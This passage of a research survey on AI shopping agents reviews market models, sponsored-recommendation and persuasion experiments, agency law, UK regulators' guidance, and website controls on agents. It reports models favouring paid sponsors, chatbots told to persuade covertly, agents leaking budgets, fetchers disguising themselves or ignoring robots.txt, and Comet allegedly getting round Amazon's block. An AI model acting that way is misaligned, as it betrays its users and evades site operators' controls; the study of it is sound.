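The seller outside the platform gains in every case because it sold nothing to these shoppers before. The platform would generally do best by combining an agent with the two better products, but it may still earn less than it did without AI. The model has only three products, which cost nothing to make, and for some values it has no stable set of prices under an assistant. The model shows that accurate recommendations can coexist with higher prices, but it is less useful for predicting how often they will.

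### What the market learns about sellers

Shoppers also depend on one another's experience, and agents can change how that experience accumulates. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) models shoppers who arrive one after another, each looking for a seller that meets a particular need, such as a caterer for a party. A shopper or agent can check several things before buying, though checking takes time or effort, and learns the rest after buying. The platform shares the results with later shoppers. The model assumes that all feedback is honest, and its main version assumes fixed prices.

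In the long run, shoppers either learn accurately how good a caterer is or stop checking it. A good caterer can have a run of bad luck early on, and once nobody thinks it is worth checking, no new evidence can correct the mistake, because no shopper has a reason to try it just to inform others.

Making checks easier reduces this problem, because shoppers will keep checking a caterer that looks less promising. Lucier and colleagues prove that, in the main model, easier checks never make the long-run outcome worse for shoppers. The effect of more thorough checks depends on what the platform records.

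Suppose a good caterer has a suitable menu for 80% of shoppers and a poor caterer has one for 20%, and each can handle the guests' allergies half the time. Agents now start asking about allergies before booking, which spares some shoppers a bad party. If the platform records each answer, it still learns which caterer has the better menu. If it records only whether the caterer passed every check, the good caterer now fails 60% of the time instead of 20%. A failure is also weaker evidence that a caterer is poor, because it is now only 1.5 times as likely with the poor caterer as with the good one, down from four times. Later shoppers may abandon a good caterer as a result.

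Lucier and colleagues ran simulations with 15 sellers, 5,000 shoppers and five possible checks. When agents made all five checks before buying, an average of 13.3 sellers remained in use if the platform recorded each result, but only 6.7 if it recorded just a pass or a fail. The estimated benefit per shopper was 0.92 with the full records and 0.76 with the pass-or-fail records. Even with pass-or-fail records, more thorough checks benefited shoppers in the main simulation, so sellers bore much of the harm.

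Better records still leave a problem when sellers can change their prices. Thorough checks leave each shopper with fewer suitable caterers, so those that pass face fewer rivals and can charge more. Cheaper checks still help shoppers when prices can change, but the proof covers only markets where all the surviving sellers are alike.

### Fees that are hard to compare

Sellers can also make their prices confusing. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, by Ning, tests this with two simulated sellers of subscriptions. Each adds a monthly markup of 0, 4 or 8 units and describes its fees in one of three ways: plainly, with the clauses reordered, or with annual and per-100-unit figures that the buyer has to convert. Every description includes all the fees, and at a given markup the customer pays the same whichever one the seller uses.

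The buyer was Qwen3-8B, a small language model, which got one of two kinds of help. In the calculator version, the model turned each contract into an arithmetic problem, and ordinary software worked out the answers and picked the better offer. In the disclosure version, the model received the correct total for each contract but made the choice itself. The calculator version chose the best option 84.00% of the time, compared with 68.57% for the disclosure version.

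Those percentages give equal weight to every combination of markup and description, but real sellers would use whichever earned them the most. Ning therefore calculated the combinations that neither seller would want to abandon, and took the outcome that was worst for consumers. The average consumer gained 53.06 units with disclosure and 32.92 with the calculator.

The calculator version lost its lead because sellers could still profit from confusing descriptions. In one case, the model left out some charges, so the software calculated totals of 129 and 162 instead of 166.8 and 288. The calculator version then chose an offer worth 60 units to the consumer over one worth 121.2. Against a rival with a markup of 4 and reordered clauses, a seller earned 28.23 units by doing the same and 17.73 by describing the same price plainly. With disclosure, the seller earned most against that rival by adding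 no markup and using plain language.

Accuracy can also be misleading because it doesn't measure the size of mistakes. Ning gives an example with three options worth 100, 99 and 0. A buyer who picks the best option 90% of the time and the worst otherwise gets 90 on average. A buyer who picks the best 80% of the time and the option worth 99 otherwise averages 99.8. But the size of mistakes doesn't explain the experiment's result, because consumers also lost less on average with the calculator version, across all its decisions. Its mistakes occurred where sellers could profit from them.

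The ranking is less certain than these figures suggest. When Ning fixed the sellers' strategies using 32 scenarios and tested them on 16 others, disclosure beat the calculator by 25.51 units, with a 95% interval from 10.69 to 42.08. But when Ning recalculated the strategies for resampled sets of scenarios, the difference ranged from −13.32 to 33.77, so the calculator sometimes did better. Most of the consumers' gain came from sellers' profits. The total benefit to everyone rose by only 5.64 units, before subtracting the cost of producing verified totals.

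Sellers would gain nothing from complicated descriptions if the buyer always calculated and compared correctly. Stronger models may therefore remove much of this problem for fees that a contract states in full.

### When everyone's agent picks the same seller

Human shoppers have varied tastes, which spreads sales among many products. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) argues that agents may reduce this variety because language models tend to reproduce average preferences and developers train them on overlapping data in similar ways. The ACES experiments showed that different models favour different products, but a single model could choose for millions of people.

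Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated a freight market in which 50 firms used agents to choose among 20 haulage companies every day for 30 days. On the first day, GPT agents sent between 34 and 38 of the 50 requests to the same company. Claude and Gemini agents also chose it first more often than any other company.

This concentration then weakened. The favourite company didn't have enough lorries, so it turned customers away and its price rose. Agents began trying cheaper companies, including new ones with no ratings. Demand might stay concentrated for longer in markets such as chairs and software, because a chair maker can usually increase production and a software company can serve almost any number of customers.

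Showing agents more companies made concentration worse for two of the three model families, especially when the list grew from 10 companies to 15. One reason is that wider search, which is supposed to increase competition, also let more agents find the same favourite. If each agent sees three of the 20 companies at random, the favourite is on 15% of the lists, but if each sees 15, it is on 75%.

Using a mixture of models had no clearly detectable effect. Showing how much capacity each company had left cut concentration by a third and doubled the benefit to the firms sending goods. But Ezaki and colleagues designed the market so that a company's quality never affected its deliveries. So the results show how demand can bunch together, but not whether customers would get worse service.

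### What happens to advertising

Platforms sell advertising because people have time to look at only a few products. An agent can look at far more and may ignore a striking photograph. *Agentic Web* (2025) describes advertising, the economic foundation of the consumer web, as "actively threatened" by agents. Some of the pressure on advertising comes from AI that only answers questions. A Pew Research Center analysis from July 2025, cited in *Straight to the Product* (2026), found that Google users were less likely to click on links when an AI summary appeared.

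Sellers will probably still pay to be chosen, but what they pay for will depend on how open the market is. Rothschild and colleagues expect some form of paid ranking wherever one company controls which sellers an agent can find. In a more open market, they expect reliable customer feedback to become the scarce resource, and businesses to offer early users better prices to get it.

Sellers could also pay part of the cost of having an agent inspect their products. *Subsidizing Sequential Search* (2026) models a market in which each inspection uses a token that costs the consumer money. A seller can buy tokens from the platform and give them to the agent, which lowers the consumer's cost of inspecting that seller's product. If the platform charges more for these tokens, agents inspect fewer products and are less likely to find a suitable one. Platforms could therefore replace some of their lost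 advertising income by selling tokens, but partly at shoppers' expense.

Platforms could instead charge users a subscription. That might suit people who buy a lot, but others would have to pay for services that advertisers used to fund.

### Small sellers

Agents could bring small sellers customers who would otherwise never have found them. Guo and colleagues report that Amazon's Shop Direct now includes more than 100 million products from over 400,000 outside merchants. Amazon's AI can place a customer's order for any of tens of millions of these products. The new haulage companies in the freight simulation also won work, even though they had no ratings.

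But small sellers are also more exposed to some of the problems in these models. A new caterer can lose its future customers after a few early failures because, unlike an established one, it has no track record to offset them. If sellers have to pay for agents to inspect their products, large firms can afford more inspections.

Access may also depend on which companies control the agents. Rothschild and colleagues warn of "agentic walled gardens", in which agents can deal only with businesses that their provider admits. In March 2025, for example, Meta gave businesses on Facebook and Instagram free service agents that only users of its platforms could reach. A provider can keep fraudulent sellers out of its walled garden, which helps honest small firms that buyers don't yet know. But it can also charge those firms heavily, because they have no other way to reach its users.

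### People with weaker agents

Shahidi and colleagues expect some companies to offer a limited agent for free and a better one for a fee. People with weaker agents may get worse deals without noticing, as those with weaker agents did in Project Deal. They may also attract sellers who want to exploit their agents' mistakes.

Ning's experiment shows how large this effect could be. When Qwen3-8B had no calculator or verified totals and sellers had chosen their most profitable strategies, the average consumer lost 31.00 units if the model could write up to 256 tokens of reasoning and 1.12 units if it could write up to 1,024. On average, consumers in both groups would have been better off buying nothing.

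Sellers in this experiment knew that every buyer had the same kind of agent. In a mixed market, a seller that raised its prices to exploit weak agents would lose customers with strong ones, so the strong agents could also protect people with weak agents. That protection would disappear if sellers could recognise a weak agent and show it different prices or more confusing terms.

People who don't use agents could also be affected. Lucier and colleagues point out that the information early adopters generate may be less relevant to other kinds of customers. If the first people with agents mostly hire caterers for large office parties, their feedback may not help someone planning a family meal very much.

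### Evidence from real shoppers

Field experiments offer some evidence that AI can help inexperienced shoppers most, although they test AI that retailers provide, not agents that shop for users. In one comparison in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), access to a generative AI feature raised sales by 8.2% among customers who had rarely logged in before, but by only 0.6% among frequent visitors. Sales rose by 7.5% among customers with few past purchases and didn't rise among those with many. The difference between newer and older accounts could have been due to chance.

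Higher sales don't necessarily mean these customers were better off. Some may have found a product they could not find before, while others may have bought something they didn't need. Guo and colleagues also cite research in which voice shopping assistants increased spending and AI-enhanced search increased purchases, but it is equally unclear whether those customers benefited. These experiments compare customers who have an AI feature with customers who don't, often within one shop, so they can't show how sellers would change their prices if everyone had the feature.

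## Does the agent serve its user or the company that runs it?

The market model of Guo and colleagues assumes an AI that ignores what the platform earns. A company that takes fees from sellers has a reason to build one that takes those earnings into account. Suppose two office chairs meet the buyer's request, and the maker of one pays the agent's operator $20 per sale. If the agent recommends that chair, the buyer can't tell whether the $20 influenced the recommendation.

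### The agency problem

Economists call this an agency problem. A principal hands a task to someone with different interests, and can't supervise every step without losing the benefit of delegating. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) combines the economic theory with the common law of agency, the rules courts have developed for people who act on someone else's behalf.

Part of the problem is that the buyer of the chair can't easily judge the agent's ability beforehand or its work afterwards. The law requires a human agent to disclose facts that matter to the principal. Kolt doubts that this duty can be applied straightforwardly to AI agents, because researchers can't yet reliably establish what an AI agent "knows" or whether it reports that knowledge honestly.

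The agent also has discretion, since no instruction covers everything. Agency law expects a human agent to make reasonable inferences about what the principal wants, and sometimes to ask. AI shopping agents often infer what the user wants but seldom ask.

Agents also owe a duty of loyalty. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of American common law, bars them from profiting from deals they make for the principal, helping the other side, competing with the principal, or using the principal's confidential information for anyone else's benefit. A person hired to find a chair who secretly took $20 from its maker would break the first rule. But under the *Restatement* only people and organisations can be agents, so software can't owe these duties. To enforce them, the buyer would have to show that the company running the software had agreed to act on the buyer's behalf,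 which the company may well deny in its terms of service.

### Do the usual remedies work?

Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of controlling an agent, work less well on AI agents than on people.

A firm can motivate a salesperson by paying for results because the salesperson wants money, but a language model has no use for it. Kolt argues that training a model to value its own resources would backfire by creating the conflict of interest that agency law exists to prevent. Incentives also address motivation, but AI agents often fail because they are incompetent, which may explain why some models missed a cheaper but otherwise identical product.

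This is right about the software, but the company that runs it does want money. A fine or a lost subscription can change how the company trains and instructs its agent, and agents respond to instructions. Unfortunately, a seller's fee can do the same. Kolt notes that profit-making corporations develop the most advanced agents, and that these agents are not single-mindedly loyal to their users.

Monitoring is difficult because an agent may act faster than anyone can follow, on tasks whose results are hard to judge. Kolt cites Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who point out that it is odd to ask people to check systems designed to outperform them. Other AI systems could do the checking, but they can fail in the same ways.

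Users have more trouble than regulators in detecting whether sponsorship affects an agent's recommendations. Someone buying a chair sees one recommendation, but a researcher can give the same agent the same request a thousand times, change which chair is sponsored, and count how often the answer changes. This test can't be done on a human estate agent, but it requires the model and instructions that the company actually uses, which outsiders rarely have.

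A principal can hold a human agent to account by dismissing them, suing or warning others. Kolt points out that penalties and disgrace don't matter to software. They do matter to its owner, and dropping a shopping agent is much easier than shutting down one that runs a critical system. But people drop an agent only if they notice that it has served them badly, and in Anthropic's Project Deal, people with the weaker agent didn't notice.

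### Paid placement

There is good evidence that a company can turn an assistant against its user with little effort. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how models handle conflicts between a company's advertising income and the user's welfare. In one test, models could recommend a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, although they were only mildly encouraged to favour the sponsor. Goodie, a marketing company, lists some of the rates: 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, about 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. The spread suggests that training makes a large difference.

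These models could probably compare prices correctly even when they favoured sponsored flights. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments with twelve models and found that the bias towards sponsored products disappeared in all twelve when the user added a request of about thirty tokens for a comparison table. The replication also ran into three programming faults that the original paper's description would not have ruled out, so exact percentages from such experiments deserve some caution.

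The remedy takes little effort, but the user has to suspect a problem first. It also helps less when a user has told an agent to go ahead and buy. *Just Ask for a Table* treats harmful sponsored products, such as payday loans, as the exception that matters for policy, because user education and comparison sites don't solve that problem.

Wu and colleagues measured what models recommend. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether people follow such recommendations, using 2,012 frequent readers of e-books. Each participant chose a book from a real Kindle catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored,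 or zero if they noticed no bias.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books ranked high | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
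| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made no significant difference by itself, but telling the chatbot to persuade did, and all five models were similarly good at it. The warning and labels lowered the rate by 5.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The published standard errors don't rule out a true reduction of around 12 points, but even then the rate would be much higher with the labelled chatbot than with the search page.

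How much the persuasion hurt participants is less clear. When offered the chance to swap their book for $1, about a third kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. After Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups and 1.2 in the search group. Most people who had kept their book still wanted it. Taste in books varies and sponsorship was random, so persuaded participants may have enjoyed their book as much as any other, whereas someone steered to a flight at twice the price has clearly lost money.

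Both experiments show what happens when an operator gives such instructions. They don't show how often operators do so.

### The operator's own products

A company that runs an agent may also sell its own products. A marketplace's agent could favour the marketplace's own brand of chair without any outside seller paying for it. *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (2026) tests whether models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google similarly favour their own makers when a user asks which AI model to use for coding, mathematics and other work. Advice about AI models differs from advice about furniture, though, and concern about shopping agents is based more on incentives than on measurement.

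It still deserves attention, because an advertising rule could miss it completely. No money changes hands between firms, so there may be no sponsorship to label.

### Steering that no two users see alike

Everyone who walks past a billboard sees the same claim, and a competitor or journalist can check it. An agent that knows a buyer has back pain could stress lumbar support to that buyer and price to another. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) warns that more detailed and persistent personalisation could make steering less visible. Salvi and colleagues add that outsiders can't easily audit such a system without access to its objectives and logs.

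The evidence that personalisation adds much persuasive power is weaker. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, had a model write adverts matched to people's personalities. These did about as well as human-written adverts, winning 51.1% of comparisons. In a second experiment with 800 people, the model instead used general principles of persuasion, such as authority and scarcity, and its adverts won 59.1%. People marked down adverts they recognised as AI-written, but the AI's adverts still won overall.

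So a company may not need a psychological profile to sell effectively. But a personality score is crude compared with the year of messages and purchases a personal agent may hold, and this evidence comes from single adverts rather than conversations. The danger from long-term personalisation is plausible but so far mostly unmeasured.

### One answer instead of a list

If agents replace a page of results with a single answer, as Floridi and colleagues expect, the buyer may never learn that a similar chair costs $40 less. *Just Ask for a Table* indirectly supports this worry, since the sponsor's advantage disappeared when the model had to set out the alternatives in a comparison table. In the book experiment, chatbot users saw several books at once, but persuasion still changed what about a third of the users chose. Showing alternatives may therefore help only if the agent describes them fairly.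 Neither study varied only the number of options, so neither shows how much giving a single answer matters.

### Do users stop judging for themselves?

The CMA sees a risk that people who defer too readily to a shopping agent could gradually lose the habit of checking its choices and become less able to spot errors or step in.

In the book experiment, only 22.3% of the people who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias. Of the products those people named, 80.1% were sponsored, so most people missed the bias because they never became suspicious, not because they couldn't work out what the chatbot was promoting. The chatbot groups were more satisfied with the experience than the search group, but no more confident that their book suited them. The available evidence covers only single occasions.

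None of this shows that people's judgement declines as they use an agent. To show that, a study would have to follow people over months and then test them without the agent, or plant errors and see whether long-term users catch fewer of them. Losing some skills may also be harmless. A buyer who forgets how to compare armrests has lost little if the agent compares them well. But buyers still need to be able to tell when the agent is wrong, and they get no practice at that if they never see the alternatives.

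### What the CMA published

The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers*, published on 9 March 2026 alongside guidance for businesses, warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant" and might steer people towards products that are more profitable but suit them less. It also describes lock-in, where a user finds it hard to leave an agent that has learned their preferences over a year if they can't take that memory to a competitor.

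The CMA describes an imaginary agent that manages a household's shopping, subscriptions and bills. The dangers it lists include hidden incentives and bad decisions to switch supplier. Its suggested safeguards include disclosing commercial ties, asking for confirmation before risky actions, keeping audit logs, and making clear who is liable if the agent exceeds its instructions. These are illustrations, not new rules. The CMA thinks an agent that steers or misleads people in ways that harm them economically is probably breaking existing law.

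The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says a business is responsible for its AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law could face a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The CMA expects firms to train agents to respect consumers' rights, check the agents' work regularly and correct faults quickly.

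One of its examples is close to a shopping agent. A firm whose agent finds the cheapest deals should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. The person buying the chair would then learn that the agent looked at only three shops and that one of them paid a fee.

Comparing the agent to an employee shows who is responsible for it, but also how little it owes the buyer. An assistant in a furniture shop must not lie about a chair, but isn't expected to recommend a better one from another shop. Consumer law holds the agent's operator to the same standard, though many people who use a "personal" agent probably expect something closer to a lawyer's duty to act in their client's interests.

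The arrival of Meta's Muse in Britain tested this approach. The CMA works with the financial services, data protection and communications regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), sets out how existing law applies to personal agents. On 16 November the regulators wrote to ministers. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes their complaint that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open".

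Muse launched in the UK on 24 November. The CMA (2026) announced the same day that Meta had made its terms fairer to consumers before the launch, after several weeks of discussions with the regulator. It said that users must be able to control easily what an agent can access and how much it does alone, and that terms should hold no surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong. But the fairer terms do not reveal how Muse ranks chairs, and the CMA says it will keep reviewing how the product works in practice.

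### Payment details and personal data

An agent that buys things needs a delivery address and a way to pay, and a useful one may also read its user's email. But an agent can harm its user by disclosing what it knows. In bargaining experiments by Zhu and colleagues, some buyer agents told the seller their budget when asked. A human agent who did that without permission could breach the duty of confidentiality.

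The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, has warned of agents with overly broad purposes and access to more personal data than they need. Osmond and Jego (2026) object in *Mind the Gap* that an agent doesn't broaden its own purposes. If it reads medical emails while looking for a chair, a developer gave it access to the whole inbox. This correction is useful because regulators can inspect an agent's list of tools and permissions. The ICO's concern is still valid, though, since users often grant broad access to avoid repeated requests.

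On 8 October 2026 the ICO stated that an agent's autonomy is no excuse for poor compliance. Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, reports that the ICO had questioned OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about recent tests in which agents reportedly bypassed protections and reached outside systems. It had not found anyone in breach. The ICO also opened a call for evidence to inform guidance and a statutory code, and acknowledged that current ways of training models are hard to reconcile with data protection law.

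Regulators' responsibilities can also overlap. The law firm Ashurst gives the example of a payment agent that commits fraud with personal data on a streaming service, which could concern all four British regulators. A victim would have to work out where to complain. The CMA's page on Muse helps a little by linking to a single form for reporting problems with agents.

### The European Union and the United States

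Osmond and Jego explain that the EU's general law on AI, the AI Act, covers agents as "AI systems" rather than as a separate category. It divides responsibility between the provider, who develops a system, and the deployer, who uses it. They think this division fails when one company takes another's open model, adds the loop that makes it an agent and connects it to live databases, because neither the model's developer nor the deployer created the whole system.

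They also argue that the Act relies too heavily on a system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, because nobody can foresee an agent's individual steps. This goes too far for the conflicts of interest discussed here, because a company can predict that an agent told to favour sponsors will favour them, even if it can't predict each click. The British approach suggests that regulators can act on misleading or unfair conduct without first agreeing on what an agent is, and the EU has its own consumer and data protection laws besides the AI Act.

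American law has the most developed concept of loyalty but no settled way to apply it to software. Rossini's *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026) finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for the companies that develop the models. Some proposals in Congress are much narrower. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) reports that Senator Edward Markey questioned seven AI companies about safeguards on advertising and introduced a bill to ban chatbot advertising to minors. The bill would not protect adult shoppers.

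### Loyalty, disclosure or competition

Disclosure is the lightest remedy, but in the book experiment more than half of the participants chose a sponsored book despite a warning and labels. Labels may also hurt honest companies. *Monetizing Intelligence* cites an experiment in which disclosing an advert for a product that users had asked about lowered their trust in the AI, because it seemed less neutral. That reaction is correct if the AI really was less neutral, but it gives companies a reason to make disclosures as hard to notice as the law allows.

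Competition would push companies to keep their agents loyal to users if users could recognise a disloyal one. They mostly can't, and lock-in makes switching hard even for those who can. Users could pay for an agent without adverts, but *Monetizing Intelligence* points out that a better free plan reduces what people will pay to avoid advertising. A company that offers both therefore has some reason to limit the quality of the free one. Competition would work better if independent testers published how often each agent favours its sponsors, as Wu and colleagues did for models.

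A duty of loyalty differs from both because it doesn't depend on the user noticing anything. Kolt suggests several forms, including a duty to disclose conflicts of interest and a presumption of disloyalty, under which an agent would have to justify how its actions served the user. The presumption would help with proof, since only the company has the logs.

The objections depend on how broad the duty is. A duty always to choose what is best for the user would be very hard to apply, because often no product is clearly best. It could also harm other people. Kolt warns that an agent devoted entirely to one person may act at everyone else's expense. Such an agent might, for example, lie to sellers to get a discount.

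A narrower duty would forbid operators from letting a seller's payment, or their own profit, change which product the agent recommends. An auditor could test this by repeating a request with a different sponsor, without knowing which product is best. The duty would cost operators advertising income, and some would charge users instead.

The hardest question about the narrow duty is whether users could waive it. Agency law generally lets a principal consent to a conflict of interest, and a company offering an agent for free could ask for that consent in a paragraph of its terms that few people read. The duty would then be little more than a disclosure rule and would have the same weakness. To protect users further, lawmakers would have to make some conflicts impossible to waive, starting with the ones that cost users the most, such as a payday lender paying to be the agent's first suggestion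 to someone short of money.

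## May a website refuse agents?

A website can program its servers to refuse AI agents and can forbid them in its terms of service, even if they serve their users faithfully. The leading American case, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, took away neither power. It mainly concerned what a website can do about an agent that accesses the site anyway.

### Why a site might want agents out

When a person searches a marketplace for an office chair, the page also shows sponsored chairs, and perhaps a footrest to go with the one they pick. An agent can ignore these, which costs the marketplace advertising income and extra sales. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over its shopping agent. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity called the suit an attempt to suppress a competing product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling.

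*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaint that agents harm its customers by bypassing the personalisation in its pages and showing them products chosen without regard to their shopping history. Scot Wingo, whose company helps retailers optimise for agents, told Modern Retail (2025) that Amazon "doesn't want to just be the back end of the internet". These accounts could both be true.

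A news site may have more to lose, because a visit is often all it gets in return for an article. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* cites a Pew study in which Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary only 1% of the time. It also cites data from Cloudflare, which delivers pages for many websites, showing that fetches prompted by questions to AI assistants grew more than 15-fold on its network during 2025. AI platforms request far more pages than they send visitors back. That imbalance is a poor measure of how many visits a publisher has lost, because it can include crawling to train models, which never replaced a reader's visit.

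Serving all these pages also costs money. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, reports that AI crawlers tend to request rarely read pages. Its regional caches don't hold those pages, so the requests go through to its main data centres.

Security matters most when an agent signs in to a customer's account. Amazon says that Meta's agent, Muse, appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta said in its launch announcement that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because the details go into secure storage that the agent can use without seeing them. Outsiders can't easily tell which company is right, so a shop that has to deal with stolen accounts has some reason to be cautious.

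### What each control can enforce

The oldest control is robots.txt, a file introduced in 1994 that lists what crawlers may visit on a site. Compliance is voluntary. In November 2025, Amazon began using its file to disallow ChatGPT-User, the name under which ChatGPT fetches live pages for a user. But OpenAI says "robots.txt rules may not apply" to such fetches, because a person starts them. Anthropic says its bots respect robots.txt even when a user starts the fetch.

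The disagreement is about whether an agent is more like a crawler or a browser. Nobody expects a browser to check robots.txt before opening a page its user has requested. An agent also opens pages on request, but it passes them to software, and the user may never see them. This worries publishers and gives them a fair argument that robots.txt should apply to agents.

A site can enforce a refusal by answering the agent's request with an error, but it has to recognise the agent first. The easiest clue is the User-Agent string, a line of text that identifies the visiting software, but anyone can put any name there. The network address is harder to fake, and several AI companies publish the addresses they use. Sites can also look at technical details of the connection and how a visitor behaves over time.

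These checks work less well on an agent that runs in the user's browser, because the site sees the user's usual browser and IP address. The site then has to judge by behaviour, and a strict filter will also block some people. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, point out that blanket blocks and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from software, also hinder accessibility tools.

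With signed identity, a website can detect an agent that gives a false name. The agent's operator publishes a cryptographic key, the agent signs each request with a matching secret key, and the site checks the signature. Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth works this way. A valid signature proves who runs the agent, but the agent may still behave badly. Signing also doesn't stop other agents from sending unsigned requests and posing as people.

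A site that can identify an agent can charge it for access. The web's designers reserved an error code for "payment required" in 1992, but advertising and subscriptions paid for most sites instead. Cloudflare's Pay per Crawl revives the idea. When a recognised crawler requests a page, the site requires payment, and a broker handles identity, price and settlement. A crawler that doesn't pay doesn't get the page, unless it can disguise itself.

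All these methods treat access as yes or no, but a shop might welcome an agent that checks stock and object to one that posts reviews. In January 2026, Marro and colleagues proposed a file called agent-permissions.json that gives websites finer control. A site can use it to forbid agents to click certain buttons, limit them to, say, ten posts an hour, or require a person's confirmation before a particular step. The file can also point agents to an API or an MCP server and include instructions in ordinary language, such as to add "_bot" to the username of any account they create.

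Agents can ignore the manifest. Marro and colleagues expect many to comply if sites give them the chance, as the main search crawlers do with robots.txt. Sites could then concentrate on blocking the rest. Search engines, however, complied partly because sites wanted to appear in their results, and both sides gained. Marro and colleagues concede that sites funded by human attention, for example through advertising, may not want such an arrangement with agents.

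### Whether agents follow the rules

*Fetch, Read, Reuse* tested how AI search agents treat these rules between 15 September and 10 November 2026. The researchers set up two websites and asked AI services questions about the pages. Each page contained unguessable codes, so a correct answer proved that the service had read the page. The server's log showed how the service had fetched it. The researchers ran most tests at least three times, through the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google. They also tested ten consumer apps. The table covers the three services with full results.

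| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the fetcher gives | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | An ordinary browser |
| Requests per question (median) | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Asks for robots.txt | No | Yes | No |
| Requests after a temporary server error | 3–8 | 1 | 5–7 |
| Requests after "forbidden" or "not found" | 1 | 1 | 4–14 |

In the experiment, OpenAI's and xAI's fetchers never read the test sites' robots.txt files, so they couldn't have followed any restrictions in them. But because the files allowed everything, the experiment didn't show either company's fetcher entering a page that a site had closed to it.

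A busy server can also send a Retry-After message, which asks visitors to wait for a stated time, but none of the services waited. xAI was the hardest to manage in other ways too. It sent several requests at once, from more than a thousand networks. The researchers checked 100 of these networks by hand, and only 38 belonged to hosting companies, so a site that blocks by name or data-centre address would miss most of them.

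A website has even less control after its page is fetched. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI kept copies of pages and used them to answer other people's questions, largely ignoring the site's instructions about how long a copy stays valid. After a page changed, answers could reflect the old version for half an hour to more than a day. Reusing copies also undermines charging per fetch, because the publisher is paid once for a copy that may serve any number of readers.

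### What sites do to agents

A website can also let an agent in but show it a different page from the one people see. A chair maker, for example, could show invented test results only to agents. Search engines have dealt with this trick, called cloaking, for two decades. It is harder for people to notice when they read only an agent's answer, because they don't see the page for themselves as they would after clicking on a search result.

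Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, measured how often this happens on the 10,000 most popular websites. They fetched the same pages under different names at almost the same moment, with the same software and network. They fetched each page three times as an ordinary Chrome browser, because pages also change on their own as adverts rotate and headlines move, and counted only differences larger than this normal variation. Their method found 97% of the differences they planted in a test and raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of sites.

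A visitor calling itself ChatGPT-User got the same page as Chrome on 74% of sites, a different page on 5% and a refusal on 21%. The 5% includes shortened pages and pages prepared for software that can't run JavaScript, so most of the different pages are not evidence of deception. Content written only for agents was rare, but Chen and colleagues cite reports from 2026 of sponsored text and a defamatory biography that sites served only to AI fetchers.

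Refusals were the larger problem, and their rate depended on the name the visitor gave. Sites refused AI names 18% to 28% of the time, an unknown bot 5.7% of the time, and Firefox 0.5% of the time. For fetchers that act for users, 88% of refusals were not listed in the site's robots.txt. Chen and colleagues trace these refusals to a few intermediaries, which suggests that many site owners are applying a content delivery company's settings rather than their own policy.

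The 21% overstates how often sites refuse the real ChatGPT, because the researchers' requests only used its name. When they had Anthropic's real fetcher request a sample of pages, connecting from addresses that Anthropic publishes, it received 77% of the pages that had refused their imitation of it. If that held across all the sites, only about 5% would refuse a genuine fetcher. This is a rough guess because it combines two companies' fetchers and mixes pages with sites. Still, many of these refusals look like a reasonable defence against impostors.

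The study also leaves out login, basket and search pages, so it measures reading but not shopping. A site might allow an agent on its product pages but block it at the checkout.

Developers have little incentive to identify their agents honestly. A small company that gives its agent a new name might be refused by only about 6% of popular sites, the rate for an unknown bot, but that could rise towards 20% if sites learn that the name belongs to an AI agent. The company would avoid most of these refusals by calling its agent Chrome. Signed identity would help, as long as sites accept signatures from small companies as well as from OpenAI and Google.

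### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent called the Assistant. A user can tell the Assistant to find a chair on Amazon, sign in and buy it. Amazon requires agents in its store to identify themselves, and says it told Perplexity that Comet was not allowed there. On 19 August 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier. Amazon's complaint alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got round the barrier, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

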